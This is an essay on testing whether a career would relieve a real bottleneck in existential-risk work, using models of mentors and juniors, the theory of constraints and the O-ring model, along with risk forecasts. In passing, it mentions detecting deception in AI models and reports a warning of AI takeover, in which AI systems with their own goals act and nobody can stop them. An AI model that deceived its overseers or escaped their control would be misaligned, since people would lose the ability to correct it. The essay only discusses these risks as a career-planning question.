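# How to test whether a career would relieve a bottleneck in existential-risk work

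## What is a bottleneck in existential-risk work?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* argues that reducing such risks should be a top global priority. *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk*, from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, turns that argument into career advice, with pandemics, runaway climate change and unaligned artificial intelligence among its examples. 80,000 Hours was founded to help people do more good with their careers, and much of its advice rests on the idea of a bottleneck, which is the input a field most needs more of to make progress. That input may be money, a new idea, political backing, or people who can do one particular thing.

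A software engineer might read that AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe, is "talent constrained". After ten good years at a large company, the engineer applies to a dozen AI safety organisations and is rejected by all of them. The shortage could still be real and the engineer could still be good. An organisation may badly want someone who can set a research agenda and direct others, and the engineer has never done research. Or it may want more engineers but have nobody with the time to manage one.

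In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. According to its report, the field has too few senior people to supervise juniors, so organisations hold out for the rare applicant who can work almost alone from the start, and they rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust. The report is a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts. The recruiter behind Good Structures, who has helped run several dozen hiring rounds for around 15 organisations, also reports that employers struggle to find the people they want, even with hundreds or thousands of candidates for each role.

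To an applicant, this can feel like a trick. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous account from early 2019, describes 20 applications in twelve months to organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The applicant had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and produced no offer. The applicant felt they were being told that "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people".

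People still make this complaint. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked on a forum for effective altruists why top candidates cannot find roles if the problems are so neglected. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, answered that applicants with great credentials often lack the context and particular skills a role requires, and that organisations may lack the management capacity to take on more people. Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will pick whoever needs the least training, which is what employers do when they have plenty of choice. Technology companies that felt real urgency during the COVID pandemic hired fast and trained people on the job. And if organisations cannot absorb more staff, then management is in short supply.

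Nick's last point seems right, and it is a better description of the problem than "we need more people". The comparison with technology companies is weaker, because a company with thousands of employees can spread new hires among its managers and survive a few bad choices much more easily than a team of ten can.

Part of the confusion comes from the engineer taking a claim about a problem area as a claim about roles. A problem area is a broad source of existential risk that people work to reduce, such as AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. A role is one job at one organisation. Connecting the two requires a case for impact, which is the argument, with its evidence, that a particular person in a particular role would lower existential risk. A real bottleneck in the problem area is one part of that argument.

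### From talent gaps to skill bottlenecks

The first shortage people talked about was money. In 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalled that around 2012 plenty of people were interested but almost none had funds; his own organisation started out paying salaries of about £15,000 a year. Effective altruists became known for earning to give, or taking a job mainly to donate part of the income.

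By November 2015 Todd thought this had gone too far. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued that many causes had more money on the way than people able to use it. It defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. For example, if a researcher on £60,000 would advance the work far more than a £60,000 donation, the cause has a talent gap for such researchers.

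AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Two academic centres had just raised large grants but might not be able to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, and the foundation Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other donors who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few. He argued that higher salaries would not help much because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested. He also mentioned funders who were waiting for someone to show that the research could succeed. The phrase "talent gap" covers this shortage too, although it is of a different kind.

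The slogan that spread left out the *type* of talent, which the definition had named. In 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey*, organisations rated themselves 2.8 out of 4 for being "talent constrained" and 1.5 for being funding constrained, but these ratings don't show which talent they meant. In November 2018 Todd dropped the phrase. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* set out nine misconceptions, accepted part of the blame for them, and proposed that people identify specific bottlenecks and the skills that would relieve them. In this vocabulary, a skill bottleneck is a bottleneck that consists of a lack of people with a specific set of abilities.

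Todd kept a narrower use of the old term, in which an organisation is talent constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give. He also pointed out a flaw in this definition. If one organisation needs a chief operating officer and another needs a lead community organiser, neither may be very short of money, and each hire may add the same value. But the operating officer could earn a great deal elsewhere and donate it, while the organiser could not. Because the definition partly measures what the candidate could earn elsewhere, it rates the second organisation as more constrained, even though both lose equally from an empty post.

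The new term soon became a standard part of the advice. A procedure that 80,000 Hours published in September 2018 tells readers to choose two to four pressing problems, identify the key bottlenecks in each, look for career paths that relieve them, and then favour the options that suit them personally. *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020) follows the same steps in the same order. Usage has since become looser. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* now tags six of its more than 20 paths as a "Key bottleneck", including grantmaking and all of pandemic prevention and biosecurity. A tag that broad may be a good reason to look into a path, but an immunologist or an accountant cannot learn from it whether the shortage is of people like them.

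### Eight kinds of bottleneck

Todd's 2018 list has eight categories, which he intended people to subdivide. Hypothetical cases from work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war show how different the categories are.

| Bottleneck | What the field lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money from donations or fundraising | A laboratory that screens wastewater for new viruses has trained applicants and cannot pay them. |
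| Insights | New ideas about how to solve the problem | A well-staffed team has run out of promising ways to detect deception in an AI model. |
| Awareness and support | People, especially influential ones, who know and care about the issue | Health ministers do not know that mail-order DNA could help someone build a virus. |
| Political capital | Power to get decisions made | Experts back a bill on AI testing, but no senior legislator will fight for it. |
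| Coordination | Existing people and groups working well together | Three institutes study the same flaw in nuclear early-warning systems, each unaware of the others. |
| Community building | Other people who want to work on the issue | A biosecurity group depends on five specialists, and no student ever hears of it. |
| Logistics and operations | The capacity to deliver programmes at scale | A government owns enough masks for a pandemic and could not distribute them within a month. |
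| Leadership and management | The capacity to form concrete plans and carry them out with the resources in hand | An AI safety institute has money and applicants, but its two senior researchers cannot supervise anyone else. |

The table has no row for talent because people matter here through the shortages they relieve, and the same person might relieve several or none. Our engineer could speed up the search for insights by building tools for experiments, or help with logistics by writing the system that tracks the masks. At the institute in the last row, another junior engineer would make things worse by using up supervision that is already scarce.

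### What a shortage does not imply

Todd's first correction was that fields lack particular skills and rarely lack talent in general. In 2018 he listed what AI work was short of: machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and understood the safety problem; operations staff able to run a nonprofit of under 50 people; researchers who could clarify strategy questions that nobody had yet framed well; and people who had the standing to hold influential government positions and who knew and cared about the issue. The list is eight years old and out of date, but its level of detail is still right. Each entry combines an ability with knowledge of the subject, and most people who have one lack the other. More recently, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* has also treated technical research, policy and generalist work separately, while Kairos and Constellation have argued that generalists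 are now the scarcer group.

The narrower the profile a role requires, the harder the role is to fill and the worse the shortage. A severe skill bottleneck is therefore some evidence that a randomly chosen reader could not help relieve it.

An organisation can be short of money, skilled people, both or neither. *Talent vs. funding constraints* describes two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year but has searched for twelve months without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, which just covers its costs, and has had to turn suitable people away. More money would move the second organisation towards the position of the first, where the shortage is of people. Todd noted that an organisation can be short of both if its plan calls for many expensive people with a rare skill. An organisation can also be short of neither because it is waiting for managers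 or for a better plan, as several organisations in the 2018 survey said they were. A donation or a job application may do little for an organisation in that position.

An organisation can't always fill a skill gap by paying more. If ten people earn £50,000 each and the employer must offer £55,000 to attract an eleventh, fairness probably requires paying everyone £55,000. The payroll then goes from £500,000 to £605,000, so the new person costs £105,000. Todd still thought an organisation short of a role should seriously consider paying more for it. But he doubted pay alone would solve the problem, since searching and training take time and many candidates care about things other than salary.

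A job can be hard to get even when a field is short of people. Todd put the usual acceptance rate for a job application at 1–10%, so an employer three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3–30%. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes an applicant who entered 20 application processes, dropped out of three and got no offer from the other 17. If each application had a 5% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the probability of 17 failures in a row would be 0.95^17, or about 42%. With a 1% chance it would be 84%, and with a 10% chance, 17%. Real outcomes are not independent, because employers will probably find the same things missing in an applicant, and this makes long runs of failure more common. A string of rejections is some evidence of how well a person fits those particular roles, but rather weak evidence of whether the field is short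 of people.

These points don't justify vague recruiting. One participant in the thread that Nick started compared it to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city but has only enough ingredients for 50 portions. In 2018, Todd suggested that employers publish their ratio of applicants to hires so that people could plan around it.

Most of his remaining points qualify claims of shortage. Bottlenecks are a matter of degree, so a donation usually still helps a field whose worst shortage is of skills. They also differ between problem areas. Global health, for example, was shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks was. Many of the roles that could relieve bottlenecks are outside effective altruist organisations, in government, universities and companies, which could absorb far more people. Surveys of what employers would pay to keep a recent hire suggest that they may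 value these recruits very highly, but an employer may still have better things to do than run another hiring round. Shortages can also ease quickly. By 2018, some positions that had been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were drawing so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart.

### What a case for impact has to answer

Suppose the engineer finds a role that matches a real shortage, such as building test software for a small AI safety institute. That establishes scarcity, but not the rest of the case for impact. The full case depends on five questions.

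1. Does the role's output lower a serious risk? The institute may need the software badly and still publish results that no AI developer or regulator ever acts on.
2. Is the input scarce? An advertisement shows that an employer wants somebody. It does not show that the employer would have trouble finding them.
3. Would the engineer add to what others would do anyway? If the runner-up for the job would have built much the same software, the institute gains little from having this engineer in particular.
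4. Could the role do harm? Software that exposes a model's weaknesses may also help a developer build a more powerful one sooner, and a careless public test could teach attackers something.
5. Is anything else open to the engineer better? That includes other roles, a year or two of training, and staying at the large company and donating part of the salary.

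## Why can one more worker matter more at a bottleneck?

A field can do a lot of good while the next person to join it adds almost nothing. Average impact is the total effect of an input divided by the number of units, such as employees or pounds. Marginal impact is the difference that one more unit makes, and someone choosing a job is deciding where to add one more worker. Christians for Impact's *Marginal Impact* uses Wikipedia to illustrate that the first dollars an organisation spends usually do far more than the later ones. Marginal impact can also be higher than average impact. A laboratory that has already paid for its building may get more from its next £100,000 than it got, on average, from each £100,000 so far.

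The problem that deserves the most resources overall may therefore not be the best place for the next person to work. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* makes this point about areas that already have heavy investment and diminishing returns.

A small model helps show why one more worker matters a lot in some places and little in others. Its numbers are invented.

### Ten mentors and eighty juniors

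Imagine a research programme in AI safety with J junior researchers and M mentors. Each project needs one junior, and each mentor can supervise four juniors. The number of projects is then the smaller of two figures:

projects = min(J, 4M)

With 80 juniors and 10 mentors, the programme has enough juniors for 80 projects but enough supervision for only 40, so it runs 40 and half the juniors wait.

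Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input, with everything else unchanged, its marginal product. If 10 mentors can each supervise four projects and 80 juniors are available, an eleventh mentor adds four projects, but another junior adds none because no mentor is free. A junior applicant who relied on the average, 40 projects divided by 80 juniors, would wrongly expect to add half a project.

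If the programme keeps hiring mentors, each one adds four projects until there are 20, enough to supervise all 80 juniors. The twenty-first adds none, because every junior already has a mentor. Juniors are now the limit, and each of the next four juniors to arrive adds one project. Someone who heard that the programme needed mentors when it had 12, then spent years becoming one, could arrive as the twenty-first.

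*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a field with many juniors and too few senior people to mentor them. But real teams can cope in ways that the strict rule leaves out.

### When one input can partly replace the other

Juniors can review each other's work, and a mentor can run a few experiments alone. Economists often describe such in-between cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

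Y = (aJ^r + (1 − a)M^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, here the number of projects, and J and M are the numbers of juniors and mentors. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much juniors count, and mentors get the remaining 1 − a. The number r, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 the formula adds the two weighted inputs, so a surplus of juniors can fully make up for a lack of mentors. As r falls, an imbalance between the two reduces output more. (At r = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, J^a × M^(1−a).) If we count supervision places, 4M, instead of mentors, and let r fall without limit, we get back the strict rule.

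Calculus gives the ratio of the two marginal products:

mentor's marginal product ÷ junior's marginal product = ((1 − a)/a) × (J/M)^(1 − r)

With a = 0.5 the first factor is 1. There are eight juniors per mentor, so the ratio is 8^(1 − r).

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Projects | Another mentor adds about | Another junior adds about | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
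| 0 | 1 | 28.3 | 1.4 | 0.18 | 8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 17.8 | 1.6 | 0.025 | 64 |

The programme has the same 90 people in every row, but the strength of the bottleneck depends on how well juniors can stand in for mentors, so you can't judge it from headcount alone. A very high ratio, such as 64, may mean only that the other input has become nearly useless. Between the last two rows, the mentor's contribution hardly changes, while the junior's falls by about six-sevenths.

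The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r), measures how readily the mix of inputs shifts when the rate at which one can replace the other changes. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* traces it to John Hicks in 1932 and Joan Robinson in 1933, who arrived at it independently. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarce input limits output. At r = −1, ten mentors could never produce more than 20 projects, however many juniors joined them. At r = 0 there is no limit, but the programme would need 320 juniors to double its output.

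Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this number for a different pair of inputs, researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to see how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so the two inputs were strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, it was −0.10. Their theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs perfect complements. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment had become more expensive.

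With eight juniors per mentor and equal weights, an elasticity of 2.58 would make a mentor worth about two juniors. As the elasticity approaches zero, a mentor's relative value grows without limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61 for AI research, which would make a mentor worth about 30 juniors. None of these figures is about mentors, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are patchy and that it isn't clear which of their two versions is right. I think precise claims of the form "one senior is worth *n* juniors" deserve little trust.

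The answer depends on the units in the mentor example too. If we count 40 supervision places instead of ten mentors and keep the weights equal, then at r = −1 a mentor is worth 16 juniors instead of 64.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to an argument about AI and economic growth, points out that the elasticity describes small trade-offs around the present mix of inputs and may change when the mix changes a lot. For example, ten mentors might manage 80 juniors by holding group meetings, but the meetings would probably stop working with 400 juniors.

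### What a factory adds

Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints is a management theory about how the scarcest resources limit a whole system's output. Goldratt and Cox's novel *The Goal* presents the theory through a consultant, Jonah, who helps a manager save a failing factory. Jonah calls a resource a bottleneck if its capacity is no greater than the demand on it. By that definition, a factory can have several bottlenecks or none, whereas 80,000 Hours uses the word for whatever a field most needs.

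One of the factory's two bottlenecks is a new machine that is among its most efficient. It makes a typical part in ten minutes, while the older machines took fourteen minutes over three steps. But the factory had ten of the older machines, including five for the slowest step, which took eight minutes. Together those five could finish 37.5 parts an hour, compared with six for the new machine.

Jonah finds the machine standing idle because its crew is on a break. Most other machines have time to spare, so a break there would do no harm, but a break here lowers the output of the whole factory. The accountants put the cost of an hour on this machine at $32.50. Jonah instead divides the factory's monthly expenses of $1.6 million by the machine's 585 available hours and gets about $2,735. His figure isn't quite right either, because the factory pays most of those expenses anyway and its real loss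 is in sales, but it is a much better guide than $32.50 to how carefully to treat the machine's time.

Jonah's next step is the useful part for career choice. He looks for ways to get more out of the bottleneck without buying another machine: keeping it running, inspecting parts before they reach it so it never works on defective ones, and moving work to other equipment.

Suppose each of our ten mentors spends one day a week on each of four juniors, and the fifth day on visas, expenses and scheduling. An operations manager who takes over half of that fifth day's work frees five mentor-days a week. If pairs of mentors share the extra juniors, that is enough time for five more projects, compared with the four that an eleventh mentor would add. So you can relieve a shortage of mentors without being able to mentor anyone. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly says that, in practice, a good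 head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers.

Jonah also tells the factory to use its bottlenecks only for parts it can sell now. This makes sense for the factory because it has about two months left to show an improvement. But if a research field followed the same rule, its mentors would never spend time training new mentors.

### What the O-ring model adds

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, is concerned with how well people do their tasks, where Goldratt is mostly concerned with how much each resource can process. The name comes from the seals that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model, production consists of n tasks, and q is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when a given worker does a task. Leaving out capital, output is

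Y = q1 × q2 × … × qn × nB

where B is output per worker when everyone does their task perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, one bad step can ruin the result, and two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

Suppose a test of a dangerous AI capability has four tasks, each done by a different person: designing the test, building the software, running it and explaining the result to a regulator. Three of the people have a q of 0.9 and the fourth has a q of 0.5, so the team gets 36% of the possible value. Replacing the fourth person with someone at 0.9 raises this to 66%. If the other three were also at 0.5, the same replacement would raise it from 6% to 11%. The newcomer adds about six times as much value to the stronger team. If the model fits, someone with a rare skill should look for a team that lacks that skill but is otherwise strong, and be wary of teams that are weak at every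 task.

In the strict mentor model, improving anything other than the bottleneck achieves nothing. In Kremer's model, any improvement helps, but the same rise in skill helps most at the weakest task. Bottlenecks also discourage training for other tasks. If skill halves in two tasks, output falls by 75%, and so does the reward for improving at any other task. A field with poor management and operations might therefore gain little from training better researchers, and the researchers would have less reason to train.

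The model also offers one explanation for why some employers interview many people and hire nobody. A company whose other workers are excellent will spend a lot to find someone equally good, since a weaker hire would waste their work. Kremer's evidence is indirect. He shows that the model fits broad facts about wages, companies and countries, but grants that each may have other causes. I think multiplication suits a single project better than a whole field, because if one of 40 research projects fails, the other 39 can keep their value.

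### What changes with real people

The strict model, in which an eighty-first junior adds nothing, assumes that all juniors are alike. If the weakest junior with a mentor produces work worth 1 and the newcomer would produce work worth 3, the programme gains 2 by giving the newcomer the place, even though it still runs 40 projects. A junior who needs half the usual supervision also leaves mentors time for somebody else. So a surplus of juniors is a good reason for an average junior to look for another way in, but not for an exceptional one to stay away.

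A shortage of mentors does not make every experienced person useful, because a poor mentor who takes on four juniors may spoil four projects. But a second person sometimes matters most where the first is unreliable. Kremer mentions a backup pilot, who is there in case the other fails. Suppose a second reviewer catches 90% of the errors that the first misses. If the first misses 40% of all errors, the second catches another 36% of the total, compared with only 4.5% if the first misses 5%.

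A programme can also run short of several things at once. If ours has enough computing for only 42 projects, the eleventh mentor adds two projects instead of four, and the twelfth adds none. So before training for a scarce role, it is worth asking what would run out next.

Ranking everything by the worst shortage can go wrong in these cases. Suppose the programme has 40 mentor-days and 60 units of computing a week. An experiment uses one mentor-day and three units of computing, and is worth 3 points. A theory project uses two mentor-days and one unit, and is worth 4. Experiments earn more points per mentor-day, so a manager who thinks only about mentors will run nothing else. The computing runs out after 20 experiments, worth 60 points, and half the mentor-days go unused. Sixteen experiments and twelve theory projects would use up both inputs and earn 96. *Optimizing theory of constraints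 when multiple constrained resources exist* (1993) reports the same kind of failure in a planning procedure for Goldratt's theory, and recommends linear-integer programming, which finds the best mix in whole units under all the limits together. A theorist who applies may therefore be more useful to the programme than you would guess from its complaints about mentors.

The supply of an input can also change. A programme can pay a professor to supervise, or turn someone with the right experience into a manager. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. If our software engineer spent some of those ten years supervising people, they might do better to apply for a management role than to become the eighty-first junior. The weights can change too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, weight shifts from human labour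 to computing as AI becomes able to do more research tasks. If AI agents took over the experiments that juniors now run, advice based on today's ratio of juniors to mentors would go out of date.

Finally, a junior may become a mentor. Suppose the newcomer has a 50% chance of doing so within three years, and the person who would otherwise have had the place has a 10% chance. Giving the newcomer the place adds no projects now, but it later adds 0.4 of a mentor on average, or 1.6 projects a year, if mentors are still scarce and the newcomer stays in the field. A current mentor could also supervise three juniors instead of four for a year and use the time to train another mentor. That would mean one fewer project that year but could add four a year afterwards. But the 40 juniors in the queue are getting no supervision, and few are likely to become mentors by waiting.

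## How does a role connect to a lower existential risk?

An extra mentor may add four research projects, but the projects lower risk only if somebody acts on the results. Someone who wants to work on AI risk or prevent pandemics therefore has to work out which problem area an extra worker would help most, and how the output of a particular role in that area would reduce risk.

### Comparing problem areas

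Effective altruists usually compare problem areas by scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which dates mostly from 2017, calls tractability "solvability" and defines all three in numbers. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources that go into it. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person or dollar would increase those resources. *Against neglectedness* writes out the three ratios, which multiply to give the good that one more person does:

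good done ÷ extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

The percentages cancel, so the product is the marginal impact of a worker. Splitting it into three parts is useful only because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

Suppose that solving all of problem A would lower existential risk by five percentage points, and solving all of problem B would lower it by one. Doubling the workforce on either problem would solve a tenth of it. A has 1,000 workers and B has 100. One more worker makes A's workforce 0.1% larger, which solves 0.01% of A and lowers existential risk by 0.0005 percentage points. In B, the same worker makes the workforce 1% larger, which solves 0.1% of B and lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. The worker therefore lowers the risk twice as much in B, even though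 solving all of A would lower it five times as much as solving all of B.

This assumes that a hundredth of a doubling does a hundredth as much good as a full doubling. If returns instead diminish so that each doubling solves the same amount of the problem, the next worker achieves about 1.4 times as much as estimated in both areas, and the ranking stays the same.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours puts too much weight on neglectedness. Neglectedness is easy to misuse because anyone can roughly count the workers in a field, while solvability is mostly a guess. B may have only 100 workers because nobody has found anything useful for the next 100 to do. If doubling B's workforce would solve only 1% of the problem, an extra worker would do five times as much good in A.

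The formula's main problem for someone choosing a job is that it doesn't specify who the extra person is. Doubling both the juniors and the mentors in the imaginary research programme would double its projects, but an applicant can join only one group, and only mentors are scarce. A mentor may therefore do far more good in A than a junior would in B. The formula also leaves out personal fit (how well a particular person would perform in a role compared with others who might do it) and what would happen if someone else took the job. Choosing an area also doesn't determine a career path. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists areas and career paths in separate menus, and paths such as journalism and operations management could serve almost any area.

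### How large is each risk?

Researchers can't count past human extinctions, so they ask people for probabilities. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. Respondents estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause more than 10% of the world's people to die within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the estimate is 10%, compared with 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause.

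More than 150 policy experts and superforecasters contributed to an October 2024 study on nuclear war. According to PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?*, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

For pandemics, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports 2025 forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median forecast was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. It rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. If those rates held for 20 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 6% at the lower rate and 26% at the higher rate.

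We can't use these numbers to rank the three areas, because they measure different outcomes. The threshold is about 800 million deaths in the AI question, 10 million in the nuclear question and 100,000 in the epidemic question, and none of the questions is about extinction. *Prioritizing risks from AI* uses a still broader definition of catastrophe, which includes a financial loss of over $100 billion. Under that definition, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

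The best comparison on a single question comes from an older tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made predictions, tried to persuade each other and then predicted again. The totals in the table come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the nuclear figures come from the discussion below it. The AI figures come from a summary that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar, and the pathogen figures from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The last column gives Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, which were influential but are now six years old.

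| Source of risk | Experts, 2022: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction by 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 6% | 1% | about 16% |

AI ranks first in all three columns, but the estimates for the other two risks differ. Superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while Ord thought pathogens 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that Ord's total is 16 times the superforecasters'. Part of that gap exists because Ord also counted catastrophes that people survive but never recover from.

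Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but high answers from a minority pulled the mean up to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, asked of people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard, before the talk began. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that deliberately recruited 22 people who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind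 and OpenAI, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human ratings and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a much nearer date. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him warning a Toronto audience of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and nobody can stop them. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview for *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that slow them down.

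Christiano has led safety work at OpenAI and in the US government, so his warning deserves attention, but it is one person's judgement. The median expert in the 2026 survey put the chance of a mass-death catastrophe from AI by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a permanent AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe without killing a tenth of humanity.

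Past accuracy doesn't show who is right about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 questions from the tournament and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. But across all 38 questions, the more accurate forecasters held no consistent view about existential risk. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they were asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages.

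Someone choosing between two AI safety roles can often ignore the disagreement about the total risk. If one role removes twice as large a share of the risk as the other, it is twice as good whether the risk is 20% or 0.12%. The total matters when the alternative is in biosecurity or outside existential risk. Timing matters in either case, because a role that produces its first results in five years would be too late for most of the danger that Christiano describes.

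### From a task to a lower risk

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from an activity to its intended result. For a role, the chain has five links: the task, its output, the person who uses it, the decision it changes, and the resulting reduction in risk.

Suppose our software engineer has an offer from an independent evaluator, an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their models for dangerous abilities. The job is to build a test of how much a model would help a science graduate make a dangerous virus. The evaluator will run the test on a company's next model and send the results to the managers who decide on its release. All the numbers in this table are invented, and each applies only if the links above it held.

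| Link | What has to happen | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The engineer finishes a working test before the release. | 70% | 50–90% |
| Output | The test reveals a serious danger that other tests missed. | 10% | 3–20% |
| User | The managers read the result and believe it. | 50% | 30–80% |
| Decision | They delay the release or add safeguards because of it. | 30% | 3–60% |
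| Risk | The change removes this share of the danger. | 20% | 5–40% |

The first four guesses multiply to 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0105, or about a 1% chance that the test changes a release. Including the last guess gives 0.0021, or about 0.2%.

To finish the calculation, we need the size of the danger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into risk estimates using historical cases and expert forecasts. Suppose AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. If the engineer's test reveals this danger, the job lowers the chance of such an epidemic that year by 0.0021 × 0.85, or about 0.0018 percentage points,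 and prevents about 25 expected deaths.

Saving twenty-five lives would make it an excellent job. But these figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which is terrible but not an existential catastrophe. Someone who aims to reduce existential risk also has to estimate how likely such an epidemic is to lead to one. If the chance were one in a thousand, the engineer would lower existential risk by about 1 in 56 million. The one in a thousand is the least certain number in the calculation, because no epidemic in history has come close to ending humanity.

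The product can also come out too low. A company that invites an outside evaluator to test its models is probably more willing than most to act on a warning, so the decision link should reflect that. Splitting one link into four and discounting each also biases the product downward. The test may help by other routes too, for instance if a second company adopts it or a regulator asks for it. When the chances are small, the engineer can add them to get a rough total.

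### Where chains break

Some work produces results that nobody uses. For example, an evaluator might publish a careful report three weeks after a release, too late to affect the release decision, because its grant pays for reports. An official who is drafting testing guidance this spring and wants the result counts as a user, but "policymakers" is too vague.

In other cases the user exists but lacks authority. A company's safety team may agree with the evaluator's warning but have no power to delay a release. Governments may not step in either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. The US government did suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but only after their release. Anthropic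 had earlier withheld its Mythos model voluntarily. So the engineer should find out who at the company can stop a release and whether that person has agreed to wait for the test.

The true constraint may also be a later step. Christiano told Patel that if a company built a very powerful AI and delayed it for safety reasons, somebody might well steal it or the methods behind it. Then even a perfect test that led to a delay might achieve little. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate that fixing the companies' security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. If he is right, our engineer might do more good by working on security than by building another test.

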